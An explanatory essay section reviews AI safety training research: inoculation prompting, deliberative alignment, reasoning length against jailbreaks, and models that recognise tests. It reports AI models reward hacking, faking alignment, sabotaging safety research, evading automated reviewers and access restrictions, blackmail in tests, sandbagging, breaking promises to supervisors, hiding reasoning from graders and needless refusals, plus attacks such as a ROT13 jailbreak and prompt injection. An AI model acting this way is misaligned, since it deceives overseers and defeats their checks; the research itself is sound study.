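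The method is mainly used against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the visible test but fails on everything else. Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on such cheats. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before, presumably because it learned to write code without adopting the cheating. In their experiments, the method also reduced sycophancy, toxic language and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

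A model that learns to cheat can also start behaving worse in other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompt, and the model still learned to write insecure code.

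Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to reinforcement learning in 2025. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the models still cheated. Anthropic has also used the method to train its commercial models.

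Jose and Stastny replicated the effect with an open-weight model. Models that cheated after being told it was acceptable otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time with the instruction and hardly ever without it.

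### Why the name is misleading

In inoculation prompting, the unwanted influence is the training data, and the instruction changes what the model learns from it. Unlike McGuire's method, it involves no attacker, no refutation and no attempt to make the model defend anything. It is more like asking a bank employee to play the thief in a staff exercise. Because she knows the trainer asked her to play the part, she has no reason to conclude that she is dishonest. Inoculation prompting can be useful, but it therefore fails all three tests of a counterpart.

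Its limits also differ, because developers have to know which trait they want to suppress and small changes in wording can matter. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Longer training may weaken the protection. Two of their six models also became more willing to follow instructions that asked for the bad behaviour.

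The most serious problem is that the trait can remain in the model and appear when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Adolf Hitler when questions used a particular format. Without inoculation, it did so in 31 per cent of answers. Most models trained with the instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing almost never identified as Hitler once that instruction was removed. But the rate was close to 100 per cent when the instruction was restored, and it was also substantial when the models were told never to adopt unexpected characters.

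Results varied a lot between training runs and instructions. The problem was also smaller when a model learned from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. Another experiment taught models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the training instruction was repeated, a GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave malicious answers to unrelated questions about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer triggered malicious answers in the GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could still miss the remaining risk.

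Jose and Stastny also tried preparing a model before it was exposed to the bad influence, which is closer to McGuire's timing. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The model then endorsed reward hacking, even when challenged. Next, they let it learn to cheat without an inoculation prompt.

The preparation backfired. On a combined score where higher means worse behaviour, the prepared models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while models that had learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed to break the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour, and may have strengthened it. Documents that linked cheating to new ethical views did shape later behaviour as intended.

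The result resembles McGuire's paper tiger effect, since the preparation seemed to work until the model learned to cheat. The documents were also purely supportive and did not show the model a weak attack being refuted.

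## Training AI models to reason about safety rules

In reasoning-based safety training, a model learns to recall written safety rules and apply them before it answers. Adversarial training, by contrast, usually shows a model the right response without giving the rule behind it. The best-known kind of reasoning-based safety training is deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024. It requires a reasoning model, which writes out its working (its "chain of thought") before it gives a final answer.

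OpenAI's announcement *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks and needless refusals to two features of earlier safety training. Models had to answer immediately, even when a request was difficult. Developers also never showed them the safety rules, and used the rules only to label examples from which the models had to infer the desired behavior.

### The four steps

Suppose a user says he is writing a crime novel and asks for a phone call in which a thief gets a passcode out of a bank customer. He wants every line to be good enough to work on a real person. Developers could use this request in training as follows:

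1. They start with a model that can reason and is helpful, but has had no safety training. They put their rules on fraud in its system prompt, followed by the request. The model writes reasoning that refers to the relevant rule, and then an answer. It might offer a tense scene that leaves out the lines a thief could reuse.
2. A judge model that can also see the rules scores the result. The developers throw out low-scoring attempts, such as one that concludes that anything is allowed in fiction.
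3. They delete the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning still refers to the fraud rule, so the model has to store the rule in its weights to predict that text well.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests without the rules in front of it. The judge, which still has them, scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

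The developers need written rules and a set of requests sorted by subject, but nobody has to write or label the answers.

OpenAI published an example of its o1 model's output after this training. A user sent a message in ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told the model to complete the request without printing the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded a question about how to handle payments for a pornographic website so that the police couldn't trace the owner. The reasoning included the points that running the site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggested a crime. It then cited the policy against helping people break the law and identified the code as a trick, and o1 refused.

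Later work suggests that the last step, reinforcement learning, matters. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning alone gave unstable safety gains and weakened reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both more consistently. Researchers outside OpenAI often have a large "teacher" model write the reasoning and train a smaller model on it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger teachers gave harmful responses to fewer of the training prompts, so the filter has more to remove when the teacher is small. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) points to another weakness, that fine-tuning gives equal weight to the recited rules and the analysis that follows. A model could then improve its training score by reciting rules more accurately without applying them any better.

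### From o1 to GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's 2024 tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. This suggests that o1 was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just refusing more. But o1 was also the first of OpenAI's models to reason at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the safety rules.

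By 2026, teaching models to reason about rules had become one training method among several. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company taught the model its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, through many examples of the principles applied to real situations. It also used adversarial training and changed the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort and without the usual outside safeguards.

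| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or access restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking the test's own infrastructure when a hacking puzzle proved too hard | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training GPT-6 Astra, and it did not create training tasks to resemble the third, so the improvements are unlikely to come from memorised answers. But so much else changed between the models that the improvements can't be credited to reasoning about rules in particular. In the second test, GPT-6 Astra still tried to get round nearly one in five restrictions.

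### Longer reasoning and clear rules

If models resist manipulation by reasoning, more reasoning should make them more resistant. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them on the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, where an attacker could write almost anything. The attacker might try to make the model answer 42, or give the right answer plus one.

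One attack filled part of the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a model that reworded its attack up to 25 times. Others hid instructions in a web page. The attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the defending model reasoned for longer.

Extra reasoning helped much less when the rule was open to interpretation. In one example, the attacking model reworded a request about hiding dangerous plans from a crisis helpline as a general question about online privacy. Answering the reworded question might not break any rule, but the answer could still help someone hide those plans. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute such failures more to how the test scored answers than to the model. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't close a loophole in it.

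Forty testers found it harder to make o1-preview break rules when it reasoned for longer, even though the rules covered subjects that are rarely clear-cut, such as extremism and self-harm. The testers didn't know how much the model was reasoning. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
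|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level roughly doubled the work of finding a jailbreak. Each average is based on only 20 successes, so the small differences between the middle levels mean little. A dozen extra attempts would hardly deter a determined attacker.

Attackers can also try to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made o1-mini in particular easier to fool. The thief in the bank call uses a similar tactic when he hurries the woman.

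Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the work with 12 models whose weights are public. They cut the reasoning off at a set length, or inserted the word "Wait" to prolong it. The prompts told QwQ-32B to ignore injected instructions, which gave it a clear rule to apply. It ignored about 35 per cent of them when limited to 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75 per cent when limited to 16,000. Longer reasoning made little difference to how the models handled plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 per cent of them at every length.

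Longer reasoning also creates a risk if the attacker can read it. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so at least once is:

P ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 100,000, the minimum risk is 0.1 per cent for 100 tokens and about 15 per cent for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning, one model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent as the reasoning grew longer. This score exaggerates the practical danger, because an email assistant does no harm if it writes out a thief's hidden instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it. The danger is greater if the reasoning contains a passcode, or if the assistant can send emails while it is still reasoning.

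Extra reasoning also doesn't replace training on attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already resistant, and proposed that a model can apply its rules to an attack more easily when parts of the attack resemble its training data. If so, adversarial training makes later reasoning more useful.

### Reasons and examples

Developers can try to train a model to behave well in new situations by showing it good conduct, explaining why the conduct is good, or doing both. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared these approaches. In tests, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a strong goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime.

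| Further training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discussed the model's ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |

The researchers produced the third kind of example by adding an instruction such as "You are deeply committed to honesty" to the prompt, collecting the answers and deleting the instruction before training. Deliberative alignment also deletes the safety rules from the prompt before training.

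A less similar kind of training was even more efficient. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples, and the model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. Something it learned from advising people carried over to its own conduct.

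It is less clear that the reasons alone made the difference. In a final step, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. Yet the unrevised advice also came from a model told to follow the constitution, so it presumably contained reasons too. Mediocre reasons may teach a model little more than plain examples do.

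A toy experiment isolates the effect of reasons better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed such preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted both explanations, so the documents determined what each copy learned from them.

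They then tried the method on a more serious case, in which a company email agent discovers it may be replaced and can harm people to prevent this. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
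| Documents about the rules and reasons, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful action. They may understate how well deliberative alignment works, because the comparison copied its fine-tuning stage but not its reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-32B, the version with written reasoning also caught up when trained on far more conversations, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

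Li and colleagues also compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that added reasons and one that added detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, but they differed more in their effect on policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 per cent with sub-rules and 2 per cent with reasons. Similarly, a customer who knows why a code is private is harder to persuade to share it with someone claiming to be from the security department.

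Good conduct can also generalize when training doesn't explain the reasons for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, though, a model produces its own attempts and may find its own reasons, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' plain examples gave it finished answers to copy. Kutasov and colleagues think reasons and examples work best together. The cheese experiment supports this view, since documents without the conversations had a weaker effect.

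### Models that recognise a test

All of these results come from tests, and a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. This problem became prominent in 2025, when Bronson Schoen and colleagues tried to train models out of covert rule-breaking, such as secretly falsifying records to avoid a penalty. They found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment", and that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training carried over significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders. Such training may therefore appear to work partly because models get better at spotting tests.

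In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced this habit to an earlier stage of o3's development. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that is outside the task's story. During reinforcement learning meant only to improve the model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training included no such tests.

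The table shows what had changed by the time OpenAI released o3, after safety training. A dash means the researchers give no figure.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Deliberately doing badly on questions to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

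The large apparent improvement in the first row may have come from the model learning to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account. The researchers could not yet tell whether this had happened. In the last row, both measures got worse. Most users will never see metagaming. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns in a sample of production ChatGPT traffic, though they could count only what the model had written down.

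This weakness also affects the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says the model's results need to be read alongside signs that it recognises tests. Building tests after training prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it could still recognise that it is being tested.

### Whether the training survives

Developers often keep training a model after teaching it safety rules. *ThinkSafe* (2026) warns that training for better reasoning can weaken earlier safety training. By contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved reasoning without weakening safety.

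Both can be right, because the outcome depends largely on what the later training rewards. A model being trained to solve equations gains nothing by breaking a rule about fraud. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies tasks in which breaking a stated requirement earns a higher reward. It reports that ordinary feedback on such tasks can strengthen rule-breaking without any attack on the model, even as the model does more genuine work.

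To check whether their gains lasted, Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model different safety training, then put them all through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on Anthropic's constitution kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve. This was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

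Højmark and colleagues show a problem that safety training may face. They trained copies of an unfinished version of o3 on invented documents about what its grader rewarded. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that they needed to finish their work.

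Late in reinforcement learning, the model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so its honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought the grader preferred. These versions had received no safety training, so the result doesn't show that deliberative alignment fails. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* raises the possibility that safety training removes or only hides this tendency, and that more reinforcement learning brings it back.

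### Does the reasoning drive the answer?

Deliberative alignment assumes that a model's written reasoning helps determine what it does. The model might instead reach its answer some other way and write reasoning to match, just as a customer who wants to believe a caller may find reasons to.

The experiments on reasoning length favour the first view. When Zaremba and colleagues had models reason for longer and changed nothing else, clear-cut attacks succeeded less often, so the extra reasoning must have helped. o1 would also have struggled to apply a rule to the coded message before decoding it. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training in which half of the examples start the model off with unsafe reasoning that it has to overcome, which would be pointless if planted reasoning never affected the answer.

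The same paper contains evidence for the second view. Its tests suggest that models distinguish safe from unsafe requests better in their final answers than in their reasoning. If the answers simply followed from the reasoning, they should not be better at this than the reasoning is.

Policy misuse, in which the model cites a rule to support what the rule forbids, is another sign of rationalisation. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes "incredible feats of mental gymnastics", in which a model persuades itself that its developers wanted the misconduct. This is an interpretation of the model's reasoning, but it fits what Li and colleagues measured.

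Some influences on a model's behaviour don't appear in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the written reasoning in those episodes mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the activations that represented the grader changed the model's behaviour.

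Reasoning probably determines some decisions and has little effect on others. It probably matters most when a task needs several steps, as decoding does, and least when the model can recognise the request at once. Reasons can also affect behaviour without appearing before each answer. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the separate reasoning stage in their training data, so the model learned from explanations addressed to users. Li and colleagues' models behaved better after training on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning than after training on conversations with it. In both cases, the reasons seem to have changed what the model was inclined to do before it began to answer.

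*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* proposes rewarding safe reasoning as well as safe answers, which developers could use to try to make a model's answers follow from its reasoning. This risks teaching the model to write the reasoning that graders reward and leave out the rest. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders at OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes seen the reasoning by accident during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. As models get better at this, safe-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence of good intentions.

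### If-then plans and ethics courses

Deliberative alignment partly resembles an if-then plan. A recognised cue, such as a request to help with fraud, triggers a stored rule, and the model practises without the rule in front of it, as people do when they rehearse a plan. But unlike an if-then plan, which links one cue to one response, a safety policy covers many cases and needs interpretation. The policy is closest to the plan "If a caller asks for my code, then I will work out whether he is genuine", which is a poor plan for a person.

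If-then planning and deliberative alignment work in nearly opposite ways, so they are not counterparts. An if-then plan spares people from having to think, whereas deliberative alignment gets a model to think more, and models become easier to fool when an attacker cuts their reasoning short. Both methods fail if the person or model doesn't recognise a disguised cue, but a model has an advantage because it can use thousands of tokens to uncover the cue without time pressure.

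A simpler measure in the GPT-6 Astra tests is more like such a plan. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when they must stop and ask the user, for example before certain purchases. The cue is the agent's own next action, so a thief can't hide it just by calling the payment something else. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4 per cent of tests designed to provoke them, compared with 38 per cent without it. GPT-6 Astra's rate was already low at 6.8 per cent, and the policy reduced it to 4.3 per cent. Unlike a person relying on a memorised plan, however, the agent had the policy in its prompt throughout.

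Ethics instruction is a better match for reasoning-based training. Students read principles, discuss the reasons for them and apply them to cases, and the models in these experiments trained on much the same material. For example, Kutasov and colleagues' conversations about users' dilemmas would suit an ethics seminar.

Training can also fail in similar ways in people and models. Ethics professors behave much like other academics despite their expertise, and a model can know a rule yet twist it to excuse harm. Soldiers may give better answers on a survey than they would in front of their unit, just as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. As with adversarial training, the comparison does not hold for how the effects of training fade over time.

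The test of process is harder to settle. A student can reject an argument and finish the class with the same views, while a developer keeps adjusting a model's weights until its answers improve. It is also unclear how much reasoning guides the conduct of either students or models. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on examples alone with training on examples plus reasons, which the trials of ethics courses did not do. In a comparable trial with people, researchers would teach two groups the same cases, explain the principles to only one group, and weeks later observe how both behaved when they didn't know they were being tested.
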